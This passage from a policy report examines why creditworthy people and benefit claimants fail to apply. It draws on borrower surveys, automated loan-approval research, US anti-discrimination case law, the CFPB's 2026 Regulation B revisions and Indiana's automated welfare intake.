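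Ladeira attributes the pessimism to people relying on old information. Discouraged borrowers above the cutoff were about 6 points more likely than similar approved applicants not to have checked their credit score or report in more than two years, or ever. They were also about 9 points less likely to have high numeracy. But a 6-point gap can't explain most of the discouragement, since most people in both groups had checked within two years.

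### The effect on total borrowing

Ladeira also estimates how much credit goes unclaimed. In 2018, about 11% of households that wanted a credit card didn't apply because they expected a refusal. Americans opened 67.7 million cards that year. If those cards represent the other 89% of demand, the missing 11% comes to about 8.4 million applications. Approved borrowers in the survey obtained $6,240 on average, which brings the total to $52.4 billion, or 6.0% of American credit card debt. Taking 44% of that gives about $23 billion, or 2.7% of the debt.

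Ladeira calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and two of its steps are questionable. It measures demand by the 67.7 million cards approved rather than by applications, which makes the missing group look too small. It also treats a new credit limit of $6,240 as $6,240 of debt, which overstates the shortfall because many people use only part of their limit. The result also depends directly on the 44%. If the true figure were 20%, the shortfall would be about 1.2% of the debt.

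The loss could matter more to individuals than one would guess from the total. The creditworthy people who were discouraged from applying gave up credit worth about 10% of their annual income, judging by similar people whose applications were approved. That credit could help a household get through a period of unemployment, though not everyone is better off with more card debt.

### Race, gender and financial knowledge

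In Ladeira's data, women were about 3 percentage points more likely than men to be discouraged, and people who were Hispanic or not White were about 2 percentage points more likely than non-Hispanic White people. Both gaps disappeared when Ladeira compared people who gave similar estimates of their own credit scores.

The gaps can still matter. The adjustment suggests that they arise because some groups think their scores are lower, but it can't show whether those groups are right. An auditor who wants to know who is missing should start with the unadjusted gap, since a woman who doesn't apply because she thinks her score is low is still absent from the lender's records.

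Rostamkalaei, Riding and Saridakis (2024), in *Does financial knowledge affect borrower discouragement among various social categories?*, used a different national survey, from 2017 to 2022. They found that people with more financial knowledge were less likely to be discouraged, though the effect varied with gender, race and occupation. Race and occupational status still predicted discouragement after they accounted for financial knowledge.

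The two studies adjusted for different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Ladeira's on race. A person can understand interest and inflation without knowing her credit score. It is also unclear how much financial education would help, because knowledge of credit may result from borrowing as well as lead to it.

Some evidence suggests that groups refused credit more often also fear refusal more. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) cites a 2019 survey in which Black and Hispanic respondents were two to three times as likely as White respondents to fear that a lender would deny them credit. In the paper's sample of mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019, lenders refused 18% of Black applicants, 11% of Hispanic applicants and 8% of White applicants. Compared with White people, the difference in fear is close to the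 difference in refusals for Black people but larger for Hispanic people, although the survey covered all kinds of credit and the refusals cover only mortgages.

Bhutta and colleagues attribute most of the gap in refusals to credit scores, debts and other risk factors. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained among otherwise similar applicants, and they think unrecorded risk factors explain at least part of it. They suggest that these findings could ease the fears of discrimination that keep some minority families from applying. The findings might do that, but a Black borrower with a low credit score who learns that lenders are treating her fairly could still be right to expect a refusal.

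### Who comes back after a refusal

Surveys depend on people's accounts of why they didn't apply. Researchers can instead use a lending platform's records to see who returns after a failed application. *What does not kill us makes us stronger* (Caglayan, Talavera and colleagues, 2022) uses records from Renrendai, a Chinese platform where individuals lend to one another. A loan request stayed open for up to seven days and failed if lenders didn't offer the full amount.

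Between 2010 and 2018, 575,965 people posted a first loan request, and 154,783 of them did not get a loan. Only 27,655 of that group (18%) tried again. After adjustment for income, credit score and other characteristics, women were 3.6 percentage points more likely than men to give up after a first failure and 2.7 points more likely after a second. More educated people were also less likely to try again, though the evidence for this weakened after the second failure and disappeared after the third.

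Caglayan and colleagues count everyone who didn't return as discouraged. This definition is much looser than the one in the American surveys, because it includes people who borrowed elsewhere or no longer needed the money. The researchers suggest that educated borrowers may expect higher incomes later and prefer to wait rather than pay high interest. If so, these borrowers left because the loan was worth less to them, not because they had lost confidence.

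Most of those who left were also probably right to do so. Of the 27,655 people who tried again, 804 (about 3%) got a loan, compared with 73% for first requests. The people who returned had better credit scores than those who gave up, so the leavers would probably have done even worse. Women's earlier exit may have saved them some effort, but it would be more worrying on a platform where second attempts often succeed.

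Caglayan and colleagues found no sign that lenders discriminated against women. The platform gave borrowers a credit score, but individual lenders decided whom to fund. The study therefore concerns refusal in general and doesn't show how people respond to refusal by an algorithm.

### What automated decisions change

The American surveys don't isolate algorithms either, because they record whether people expect a refusal but not whether they expect it from software or a loan officer. Credit scores come from an older kind of algorithm, so someone who doesn't apply because she thinks her score is low is, in a sense, responding to automation. But some people in Jappelli's 1983 data also didn't apply because they expected a refusal, and that was before automated mortgage underwriting became widespread. These surveys can't show whether scoring has made this more or less common.

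Studies of automated lending tend to start with people who have already applied. The World Bank working paper *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega, 2026) examined a pilot at a large Peruvian bank in 2012 and 2013. Small-business owners who wanted a loan answered questions on a tablet about their personality, reasoning and honesty, and software turned the answers into a score. Those who scored above a cutoff automatically got a loan offer, with the amount based on the score. The rest went to a loan officer, who could still approve them.

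The researchers compared people just above and just below the cutoff, who should otherwise be very similar. Below it, roughly 80% of both men and women got an offer. About 48% of the men had a new loan from some lender within six months, but the rate for women was 18 percentage points lower after adjusting for other characteristics. Among those who borrowed, women's loans were 61% smaller. Above the cutoff, where everyone got an offer, men and women did not differ significantly in how often they borrowed or how much, and defaults were no higher.

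Checking the bank's approvals would not have revealed the problem below the cutoff, because women got offers as often as men. Arraiz and colleagues think loan officers offered women smaller loans and women therefore declined more often. The data fit this explanation, but the researchers saw loan sizes only for people who borrowed, so they couldn't see how much the women who declined had been offered.

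The evidence that automatic approval helped women is fairly strong. Women just above the cutoff were about 26 percentage points more likely to get a new loan than women just below it (p = 0.001). The evidence that it helped women more than men is weaker. The estimated difference is 21 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 23, because only 279 people were close enough to the cutoff for this comparison. The gap may also have been unusually large at this bank, whose officers had little experience lending to small firms. Before the pilot, the same group of applicants showed no gender gap in borrowing.

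About half of the 1,883 applicants were women, but Arraiz and colleagues had no figure for the eligible population and no comparison with a period or branch in which business owners couldn't use the tool. The pilot therefore can't show whether some women applied because a test seemed fairer than a loan officer, or whether others stayed away because they disliked the idea of a personality test.

The same difficulty affects research on the Paycheck Protection Program, through which the US government backed loans to small firms during the pandemic. Arraiz and colleagues cite work by Howell and others as evidence that less human involvement in approvals can reduce discrimination against racial minorities. But a count of loans can't show whether lenders approved more Black-owned firms or more of those firms applied. Ladeira cites a study by Humphries and others that attributes small firms' lower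 access partly to difficulty finding and understanding information about the programme, a barrier that better scoring wouldn't remove.

Automation doesn't always narrow gaps among applicants. Bhutta and colleagues found that the unexplained gap in refusal rates between Black and White mortgage applicants was about 4 percentage points at financial technology lenders and 2 at others.

None of these studies isolates how much AI lending itself deters people from applying. To do that, researchers would have to tell some potential borrowers that an algorithm will decide and others that a person will, and then compare how many in each group apply. The British experiment with GPT did this for an imaginary job. Its result might not carry over to loans, because borrowers may already assume that a computer will decide.

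### Turned away by a checker

Many lenders and comparison websites let people enter a few details before they apply to see whether they are likely to qualify, sometimes shown as "approval odds". This usually involves a soft credit check, which doesn't affect their credit score. A full application normally leads to a hard check, which can lower the score slightly whatever the lender decides.

In terms of Kon and Storey's theory, an eligibility checker gives borrowers a better estimate of their chance of approval at very little cost. It could reassure someone who wrongly expects a refusal and spare someone with poor prospects a hard check and a rejection. But it won't help people who are afraid to use it. Ladeira suggests that some discouraged borrowers avoid looking up their own credit records because they confuse soft checks with hard ones, though the evidence is anecdotal.

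A checker can also deter people the lender would have approved. Suppose everyone uses one and applies for a card only if the result is encouraging. Without the checker, 5,000 of them would apply, and another 1,000 would want a card but expect a refusal, which is roughly the ratio in the New York Fed's October 2025 figures. Suppose also that the lender would approve 80% of the first group and 44% of the second, the latter figure borrowed from Ladeira's estimate.

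| | No checker | Checker right 80% of the time | Checker right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 5,000 | 3,864 | 4,296 |
| Approvals | 4,000 | 3,552 | 4,218 |
| Refusals | 1,000 | 312 | 78 |
| Refusal rate | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| People the lender would approve who don't apply | 440 | 888 | 222 |

*The example assumes that the checker is equally accurate for people the lender would approve and people it would refuse.*

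The less accurate checker cuts the refusal rate from 20% to 8%, but 448 fewer people get a card. With the more accurate one, 218 more people do. In this example, the checker has to be correct about 90% of the time before it increases lending, because people who would have applied anyway greatly outnumber those it can persuade to apply. The refusal rate falls in both cases, so it can't show whether the checker is helping.

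Real checkers will differ from the example. A lender that runs its own approval rules in advance could be right nearly every time, while a website that estimates the odds for many lenders is probably less accurate. Some people will ignore a discouraging result, and others will find a card elsewhere. If a checker makes more mistakes about people with short credit histories, those people will bear most of the loss.

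Mortgage lending has an older version of this step. Bhutta and colleagues describe how, when a person asks to be prequalified, a loan officer or an online algorithm checks her credit score and stated income and may dissuade her from formally applying. American lenders don't have to report these requests in the mortgage data. But credit bureaus record credit checks, so the researchers compared the number of mortgage-related checks with the number of formal applications.

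People with low credit scores had far fewer applications per credit check, as one would expect if lenders were turning them away early. The pattern was similar for White and minority borrowers with the same score. Overall, Black borrowers were somewhat more likely than comparable White borrowers to go on to apply, and Hispanic borrowers somewhat less likely. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent evidence that lenders discourage minority borrowers more than White borrowers.

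Black mortgage applicants had an average credit score of 685, compared with 726 for White applicants. If would-be applicants differ in the same way, early screening by score will turn away a larger share of Black borrowers, even if lenders apply it identically to everyone.

The comparison also covers only people who already had a mortgage, so it leaves out first-time buyers. It doesn't separate people an algorithm discouraged from those who spoke to a loan officer, or from those who changed their minds. It also misses anyone who entered their income into an online calculator, read that they were unlikely to qualify, and left before a credit check.

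## American law on discouraged applicants

A borrower who gives up after using an online calculator has no refusal to show a court. American judges and regulators were already facing a similar problem in the 1970s, when the obstacle was usually a manager's well-known policy. Employment law lets people who were deterred from applying claim a remedy if they can prove they would otherwise have applied. Credit law instead limits what lenders may say to discourage applicants, and the CFPB sharply narrowed those limits in 2026. None of the cases below involved AI, but anyone challenging an algorithm that discourages applicants would have to build on them.

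### Drivers who never asked for the job

*Teamsters v. United States* (1977) concerned a trucking company, T.I.M.E.-D.C., that kept Black and Hispanic employees out of long-distance driving. In March 1971 it had 1,828 long-distance drivers, of whom eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames. Most of its minority employees drove local routes or serviced vehicles. After the government proved discrimination, employees whom the company had turned down for long-distance jobs could seek those jobs with backdated seniority. But many employees had never applied for long-distance work, and the company argued that it had not harmed them.

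The U.S. Supreme Court has held that someone who wants a job but doesn't apply, only to avoid "a futile gesture", is as much a victim of discrimination as a rejected applicant. If an employer hung a "Whites Only" sign on the door of its hiring office, the Court reasoned, the victims would include everyone who read the sign and walked away. An employer can convey the same message through how it treats actual applicants, publicises vacancies and answers casual inquiries. The Court also reasoned that limiting relief to applicants would favour the worst employers, since discrimination that deterred everybody would leave no rejected applicants to compensate.

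The Court still required each employee who had not applied to prove that he would have done so if the company had not discriminated, and to supply the details of his qualifications that an application would have contained. If he did both, the company then had to show that it would have had a lawful reason to turn him down.

The government argued that the company's policy was so well known that the courts should presume it had deterred every qualified minority employee from seeking long-distance work. The Court rejected this partly because a substantial number of white local drivers, who were free to seek that work, seemed content where they were. Local drivers had regular hours and slept at home, and at two California terminals they earned more in 1971 than the long-distance drivers did. Some minority drivers would presumably have chosen to stay local too. The white drivers served as a rough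 control group, much like the applicants in the Hirevue trial who only had to click a link.

The government also argued that employees who now accepted a long-distance job must have wanted one all along. The Court noted that these employees would get seniority dating back years, whereas a driver who transferred in the ordinary way started at the bottom of the seniority list, with the worst runs and the greatest risk of being laid off. Accepting the better offer was therefore weak evidence that they would have taken the worse one. Anyone who surveys people about jobs they didn't apply for can make the same mistake by asking about a more attractive job than the one they passed up.

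Some employees had not applied to transfer because they did not want to lose their seniority in local work. The Court did not treat this as discrimination, because the seniority rule was lawful and also deterred white employees. It allowed a remedy only for employees whom discrimination had deterred from applying.

The Court said an earlier application would be the best proof that someone had wanted the job, but a trial judge could also believe evidence of an informal inquiry, or even of a wish the employee had never expressed. It considered such a claim more plausible from an existing employee than from a member of the public who might never have heard of the company. This is a serious obstacle for most people put off by hiring software. A jobseeker who closed the page after reading about a recorded interview has no colleague to testify that she wanted the job. She would also have to prove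 unlawful discrimination, and an unpleasant interview is much weaker evidence of that than a policy of refusing to hire Black drivers.

### A requirement that tidied up the applicant pool

Four weeks after *Teamsters*, the Supreme Court decided *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, which concerned a neutral-looking rule instead of a deliberate policy. Alabama required its prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, and it rejected Dianne Rawlinson because she weighed too little. According to national figures, the two requirements together would exclude about 41% of women and less than 1% of men.

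Alabama objected that these figures described the general population and not the people who had applied to be guards. The Court held that a plaintiff does not always need figures on actual applicants, because people who know they can't meet a requirement may not apply.

About 59% of women and more than 99% of men met both requirements, so women passed at about 0.59 times the rate of men, well below four-fifths. The applicant data would have looked fairer as more people who were too short or too light learned of the rule and didn't apply. If all of them had stayed away, Alabama would have rejected no one for their height or weight, and the impact ratio for the requirement would have been 1.00.

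Justice Byron White, who dissented, doubted that women seriously interested in guarding prisoners were typical of women in general. If they tend to be taller and heavier, national figures exaggerate how many of them the rule excluded. This is a fair objection to any estimate of an eligible population. The majority's answer was that Alabama could have produced better figures of its own and had not tried. Nor had it produced evidence linking height and weight to the strength that it said guards needed. (Rawlinson's victory was partial, since the Court let Alabama keep women out of jobs in close contact with prisoners in its maximum-security prisons for men.)

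A similar case against a hiring algorithm would be harder to bring. A jobseeker can compare her weight with a published minimum, but she usually can't tell whether a model would reject her, so a court might find it harder to believe that the model's standard kept her from applying. Government surveys record Americans' height and weight, but no survey records how they would score on a particular vendor's test, so a plaintiff would probably also need the vendor to run its tool on a sample of people who had never applied.

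### The 1978 guidelines and their uncertain future

Section 4D of the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule contains the allowance for discouraged applicants described earlier. It also says that if an employer fails to keep the required data and a group is under-represented in a job compared with the relevant labour market, the enforcement agencies may infer that the selection process had an adverse impact. Employers therefore gain little by failing to keep the data. This comparison with the labour market resembles the one that revealed the absence of over-55s in Barcelona, and it includes people whom New York's Local Law 144 leaves out. But the section gives no method for measuring discouragement.

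On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued the opinion that called the guidelines unconstitutional. According to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), the office objected that the guidelines allow liability based on unequal effects alone and push employers towards decisions based on race. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, has removed its references to the guidelines. So far, the EEOC has only proposed to rescind them.

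Rescission would not overturn either Supreme Court decision, and courts need not follow the Justice Department's opinion. The opinion's reasoning does not seem to threaten *Teamsters*, which concerned deliberate discrimination. *Dothard* is more vulnerable, because a minimum weight for prison guards might well pass the opinion's test. As Knappenberger describes that test, courts would presume that selection requirements are related to the job, and an employer would have to show only that a requirement is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.

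The office also wants plaintiffs to prove that the practice they challenge, not outside factors, caused the disparity. This would be especially hard in cases about missing applicants, who have many reasons for not applying. The most direct proof would be an experiment like the Hirevue trial, and only the employer is in a good position to run one.

### Why lenders may not discourage applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate against an "applicant", which it defines as someone who applies for credit. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) gives the example of a sign outside a lender's office saying that credit is available only to people under 65. If a 70-year-old read the sign and went home without applying, the lender could argue, on a narrow reading of the definition, that it had not discriminated against any applicant.

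The Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the rules under the Act, closed this gap in 1975. Its Regulation B barred statements that would discourage a reasonable person from applying, at first on the basis of sex or marital status and later also on other grounds, such as race, religion and age. The Board thought this necessary to protect people from discrimination that happens before they apply. In 1985 it added commentary extending the ban to "acts or practices". Congress seemed to accept the idea in 1991, when it told regulators to refer lenders to the Justice Department for a pattern of "discouraging or denying" applications in violation of the Act.

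Regulation B avoids the problem of proof that the truck drivers faced. The test is how a reasonable person would react, so a regulator doesn't have to find anyone who stayed away or show that they would have applied. But this also means that a successful case may not establish that the lender deterred any borrowers.

The ban's legal basis was challenged after the CFPB sued Townstone Financial, a Chicago mortgage company, in 2020 over remarks on its radio show and podcast. In one episode, a host called the time between Friday and Monday on the city's South Side "hoodlum weekend" and suggested that only the police kept the area from becoming a war zone. The CFPB argued that such remarks would discourage Black people from applying. A district judge dismissed the case in 2023, ruling that the Act protects only applicants.

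The federal appeals court in Chicago reversed that decision in July 2024 in *CFPB v. Townstone Financial*. It held that the ban on discouraging prospective applicants is consistent with the text of the Act, which authorises regulators to write rules that prevent evasion. It did not decide whether these remarks were illegal. Townstone then settled for $105,000. In 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, asked the district judge to undo the settlement, but the judge refused.

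### What changed in July 2026

The CFPB kept the ban on discouraging applicants but rewrote it, effective July 21, 2026. Under the new version, a statement counts as discouragement only if the lender knows or should know that it would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic such as race. "Statement" means spoken or written words, or visual images such as photographs and videos. The CFPB also removed the phrase "acts or practices" from the commentary.

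The CFPB also removed the "effects test". That test had allowed challenges to neutral lending policies that disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless the lender had a legitimate business need that it couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. A neutral policy now violates the Act only if the lender uses it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people because of that characteristic.

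| What a lender does | Before July 21, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a retired person not to bother applying | Banned | Banned |
| Displays a sign excluding a protected group | Banned | Banned |
| Avoids opening branches in Black neighbourhoods | Regulators could treat it as discouragement | Not discouragement in itself |
| Advertises only to one group | Regulators could treat it as discouraging others | Not discouragement of people the advertisement wasn't meant for |
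| Adopts a neutral policy that hits one group harder | Open to challenge under the effects test | Lawful under the Act unless it is an intentional proxy |

*The table covers the Equal Credit Opportunity Act only. Housing law and state law may still forbid some of this conduct.*

The CFPB argues against the effects test mainly from the wording of the Act. The Supreme Court has allowed claims based on effects under employment and housing laws, but it pointed to language in those laws about the consequences of an action. The CFPB finds no such language in the Act, and notes that the Federal Reserve Board relied only on congressional committee reports to support the test. It also worries that lenders who fear liability will take race into account when they design their policies. Opponents replied that the Senate report expressly allowed courts to consider effects, and that agencies and lower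 courts had read the Act this way for decades. They added that intent is particularly hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The CFPB responded that liability for effects could hold back AI models that might expand access to credit.

It argues for narrowing the discouragement ban because, in its view, regulators had stretched a rule about statements to cover ordinary business decisions, such as where to open a branch or hold an open house. It also argues that an advertisement aimed at one group is unlikely to discourage people who never see it. That is true in the ordinary sense of "discourage", but those people may not learn that the loan exists, in which case they won't apply, just as if they had been discouraged.

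The CFPB concedes that the rule change may lead some consumers not to apply for credit and leave others unaware of some lenders' products. If lenders move their branches, elderly, minority and low-income customers, who rely more on visiting in person, may lose easy access. The CFPB also expects some people to benefit, because lenders will feel freer to advertise to neglected groups. However, the same rule stops for-profit lenders from using race or sex to decide who is eligible for special credit programmes, which limits their options.

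Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the changes. One commenter pointed out that a lender who wants to discriminate now has more reason to do it before people apply, because people who never applied don't appear in the mortgage data. The CFPB correctly noted that the reporting law had not changed, but the commenter was worried about how lenders would respond.

On May 27, 2026, two advocacy organisations, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, sued to stop the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, as fellow plaintiffs. According to Mayer Brown (2026), these companies sell statistical analysis, software and other help with fair-lending compliance, so they also have a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs argue that Congress meant the Act to cover unequal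 effects and to ban discouragement broadly. According to Good Morning America, they also predict that lenders will market mainly to White neighbourhoods and leave minority communities to high-cost lenders.

People discouraged from applying can rarely sue on their own behalf. The CFPB notes that only an "aggrieved applicant" can sue privately under the Act. Someone who never applied might qualify, but she would first have to persuade a court that she counts as an applicant. In practice, the discouraged borrowers in the New York Fed's surveys depend on federal and state enforcers to bring cases.

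### Could an off-putting automated process count?

None of the examples in the revised rule involves a chatbot or an automated form, so readers have to infer from the rule's wording how it applies to them.

The clearest case would be a chatbot telling a retired person not to bother applying. The rule gives that statement as an example of discouragement, and nothing in it suggests that the speaker must be human. The rule also still bans interview scripts that discourage people on a protected ground, which would presumably include questions a lender wrote for a chatbot. It is harder to say whether a lender "should know" about a sentence its chatbot made up, and the CFPB leaves such disputes to whoever decides the facts of a case. A lender that ignored complaints or never tested the chatbot would have a weaker defence than one that checked it carefully.

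A process that puts people off without saying anything offensive would probably not count as discouragement. Suppose a lender requires applicants to record a video of themselves, and older people disproportionately give up. The written instructions on the screen would not lead a reasonable person to think the lender refuses older borrowers, and neither would a notice that software will assess the application. Before July 2026, a regulator could at least have argued that the video requirement was a practice that discouraged people because of their age, or have challenged its effects. Consumer advocates warned the CFPB that lenders would now be able to discourage people through design.

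Eligibility checkers probably also fall outside the ban. A message that someone is unlikely to qualify makes her expect a refusal because of her credit score, not her race. If the checker wrongly turned away more creditworthy Black borrowers than White ones, the effects test would have been the natural way to challenge it. An enforcer would now have to show that the lender designed or used the checker as a proxy for race.

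The Act does not list disability as a protected characteristic. A blind borrower who can't use a lender's form therefore has to rely on other laws, regardless of how "statement" is defined.

Employment law is broader in that an employer can deter people unlawfully without making a statement to them. In *Teamsters*, the Supreme Court included recruitment methods and the treatment of other applicants among the ways people learn of a discriminatory policy. But a jobseeker would still have to show that such a policy existed.

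### Finding missing borrowers in other lenders' files

A lender redlines when it avoids or underserves neighbourhoods because of the race of the people who live there. It may treat everyone who applies fairly, so its own approvals and refusals may show nothing wrong. Enforcers therefore compare the share of its applications that come from minority neighbourhoods with the share at similar lenders. They can do this because American mortgage lenders report the location of the property in each application.

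Suppose a lender receives 1,000 mortgage applications in a city, and 50 of them (5%) come from mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. Its peers receive 15% of their applications from the same neighbourhoods. At that rate, the lender would have received 150, so it is 100 short. Chance would typically move the number by about 11 in either direction, so it does not plausibly explain the gap.

The Justice Department used such a comparison against City National Bank in January 2023. Its complaint covered Los Angeles County from 2017 to at least 2020. Over that period, other lenders received, on average, more than six times as many applications each year from mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods there as City National did.

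To explain the gap, the department said that in 20 years the bank had opened or acquired 11 branches, only one of them in a mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhood. It said that branch, unlike the others, had no one assigned to bring in mortgage applications. City National disputed the allegations but agreed to settle for more than $31 million, most of it to subsidise loans in the neighbourhoods concerned.

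Because the bank settled, no trial tested the innocent explanations for the gap. A bank that specialises in very large mortgages for wealthy customers will receive few applications from places where homes are cheaper. Other lenders might have better-known brands there, or closer ties to local estate agents. In a country with thousands of lenders, some will always be well behind their peers. An enforcer can answer some of these objections by comparing the bank only with lenders of a similar size that offer similar loans, but each restriction leaves fewer peers and makes it easier to dispute which ones belong.

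Even a perfect comparison would not show how many people went without a loan, because some or all of the 100 missing applicants in the example might have borrowed from a competitor, perhaps on equally good terms. The method can also miss people whom every lender discourages. If all the lenders in a city adopted the same daunting online form and lost the same share of Black applicants, none of them would fall behind its peers. This limitation is serious for automated systems because many companies may buy the same software from one vendor.

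The 2026 rule makes such cases harder to bring. One commenter told the CFPB that dozens of court-approved redlining settlements had relied partly on Regulation B's definition of discouragement. The CFPB says the new version does not permit redlining and that discrimination before an application can still be challenged. But decisions about branches and advertising no longer count as discouragement on their own, and such decisions made up much of the case against City National. For mortgages, enforcers can still use the Fair Housing Act, which the rule does not alter. That act does not cover small-business loans or most credit cards.

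A lenders' group asked the CFPB to state that a lender's falling behind its peers is not enough by itself to support a claim of deliberate discrimination. The bureau declined, saying that courts were better placed to decide what evidence is enough. Enforcers can therefore still use peer comparisons, but they will need to pair them with evidence of intent, such as managers' emails explaining why they avoided a neighbourhood.

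### Sending people to ask for a loan

Lenders' files also don't show when an employee encourages one customer to apply and lets another leave. Paired testing can detect this. An investigator sends two people with similar finances but different races to make the same inquiry, and each records what happened. Unlike the correspondence studies of hiring, paired testing can show how people are treated before they apply.

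The CFPB tested how banks treat prospective applicants in *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024). Black and White testers posing as small-business owners visited bank branches in Fairfax County, Virginia, and Nassau County, New York, and asked about a loan. Bank staff encouraged 40% of the White testers and 23% of the Black testers to apply. They also suggested a different product, such as a credit card, to 39% of the White testers and 59% of the Black testers.

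The pilot used only about 50 pairs of testers, so the gap in encouragement comes to roughly eight visits. When opponents of the 2026 rule cited it as evidence that discouragement still happens, the CFPB replied that its own report had warned against generalising the findings to the wider market or to particular banks. That warning is fair when it comes to estimating how common discouragement is. The study also can't show how many real customers would have given up, because the testers never meant to borrow. A business owner who badly needs a loan might apply even if no one encourages her.

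The main finding would also be difficult to use under the new rule. In many of these visits, the bank's staff may have said nothing negative to the Black tester but been warmer to the White one. Under the rule, encouraging one group can't count as discouraging people the encouragement wasn't meant for. One commenter complained that this rules out comparing how lenders treat people before they apply, and a paired test produces only a comparison. An enforcer could still argue that the bank deliberately treated the two customers differently, but would then have to explain how someone who only asked about a loan was an applicant.

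Lenders can also test themselves, and they are best placed to find out whom they discourage from applying. Federal law encourages this testing by keeping the results of some self-tests out of lawsuits. The CFPB deleted a reference to prospective applicants from that protection. It calls the change technical, but state attorneys general fear that lenders will stop testing how they treat people who have yet to apply, because the results could be used against them.

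## Benefits: automated intake, eligibility checkers and prior authorisation

Lenders rarely publish what they learn about the borrowers they discourage. Public agencies, by contrast, count the people on their benefit programmes every month, so a sudden drop in claimants can show up in the totals even if nobody recorded the reason.

### Indiana replaces its caseworkers

In October 2007 Indiana began moving welfare claimants from local offices to call centres and a website run by IBM, under a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, measured the effect on SNAP (food aid), Medicaid (which pays medical costs for people on low incomes) and TANF (a small cash payment to poor families with children).

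Before the change, each family had a caseworker who met them in person and guided them through the forms. IBM's system split cases into tasks and put them in a computerised queue, so people spoke to someone different every time they rang. The system automated paperwork and did not use machine learning. Call centre staff still worked on the files, and the state made the final decision on eligibility.

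The call centres soon left tens of thousands of calls unanswered. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, cited by Wu and Meyer, reports that about 11,000 documents were waiting to be processed in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 had been lost by early 2009. A claimant could be refused benefits over a single missing document. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and sent notices that did not explain the mistake. One woman lost her Medicaid and then her food aid because she missed an interview while in hospital with terminal cancer, even though she had phoned to explain. An auditor reading the outcome data might have classed her as uncooperative.

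Indiana introduced the system in 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. The state halted the expansion in January 2009 because of the problems, so 33 of its 92 counties kept their caseworkers. Wu and Meyer compared how enrolment changed in those counties and in the automated ones. If enrolment had risen by 8% in the counties with caseworkers and by 2% in the automated ones, for example, they would have put the loss at about 6%. Comparing enrolment in the automated counties only before and after the change would have hidden much of the damage, because the recession was increasing demand for food aid everywhere.

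The automated counties were poorer and more rural, but the method only requires that enrolment would have followed the same trend in both groups without automation. That seems likely, because food aid enrolment in the two groups had moved almost in parallel for 18 years, and unemployment followed similar paths during the recession. Wu and Meyer left out the two most populous counties, which looked different from the rest. Comparisons with neighbouring states gave similar results.

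| Enrolment relative to other counties | Food aid | Cash assistance | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year after automation | −15% | −24% | −4% |
| Average over three years | −10% | −19% | −3% |
| Six years after automation | −3% (could be chance) | No difference | −2% |

IBM's system reached counties in groups, so Wu and Meyer also ran a stricter test that allows for shocks shared within each group. In that test, the three-year effects on food aid and cash assistance were only weakly significant, and the effect on Medicaid was not significant.

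Wu and Meyer also checked programmes that IBM did not handle. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare did not change detectably, but enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell by 2% to 3%. They suggest that claimants had lost the caseworkers who used to tell them about other benefits, in which case some people went without a benefit whose own application process had not changed. The fall could also mean that the counties were less comparable than they looked.

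### Lost at entry or at renewal

People on these programmes must regularly prove that they still qualify, so automation could reduce enrolment by keeping new people out or removing existing claimants. Wu and Meyer report both effects as changes in monthly rates. Multiplying those rates by the counties' population and enrolment in 2007 gives a rough estimate of how many people were affected.

| Programme | Fewer people joining each month | More people leaving each month |
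|---|---|---|
| Food aid | 1,400 | 1,900 |
| Cash assistance | 800 | 400 |
| Medicaid | 900 | 100 |

*Averages over three years. The increase in people leaving is only weakly significant for cash assistance and could be chance for Medicaid.*

Food aid lost somewhat more people through exits than at entry, while the other two programmes lost more at entry. The rows can't be added together because many families received more than one benefit. Someone who left and came back also counts in both columns. Exits include people who left for reasons other than a failed renewal, but the increase in the automated counties probably came mostly from failed renewals.

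Wu and Meyer attribute the differences between programmes largely to the burden of renewal. Families on cash assistance had to renew every six months and report every change in income, whereas Medicaid usually required renewal once a year. Their best evidence comes from 31,500 people who were on all three programmes just before automation. Over the next three years, enrolment in this group fell by about 10% for cash assistance, 4.5% for food aid and 0.5% for Medicaid, though the Medicaid fall could be due to chance. Since this compares the same people across programmes, the programmes' rules must explain most of the difference.

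But this comparison covers only people who were already enrolled. The number of people joining fell by 16% for cash assistance, compared with 6% for food aid and 7% for Medicaid.

The people lost at renewal differed from those who no longer got in. Those who left food aid in the automated counties had incomes about 8% lower than the comparison would predict, had been on the programme 9% longer, and were 5% more likely to live in a household with a disabled member. The people lost at renewal were therefore in greater need. New recipients were also about 9% poorer than predicted, which suggests that the people who no longer got in were somewhat better off. The patterns for cash assistance and Medicaid were similar but less clear.

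New recipients may look poorer after automation partly because some are people returning after being wrongly cut off. If the system wrongly cut someone off and she got back on three months later, she counts as a new recipient. Even before automation, people leaving food aid had lower incomes than people joining it, so more of these returns would make new recipients look poorer even if no better-off person had stayed away. Wu and Meyer think returns explain why entry to food aid recovered so quickly, but their comparison of new recipients includes people who returned.

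The study also can't tell whether people were deterred from applying, abandoned an application or were refused, because it tracks who received benefits and not who applied. Someone who gave up after an hour on hold and someone whose documents were lost are both missing from the rolls.

### Checkers that give the wrong answer

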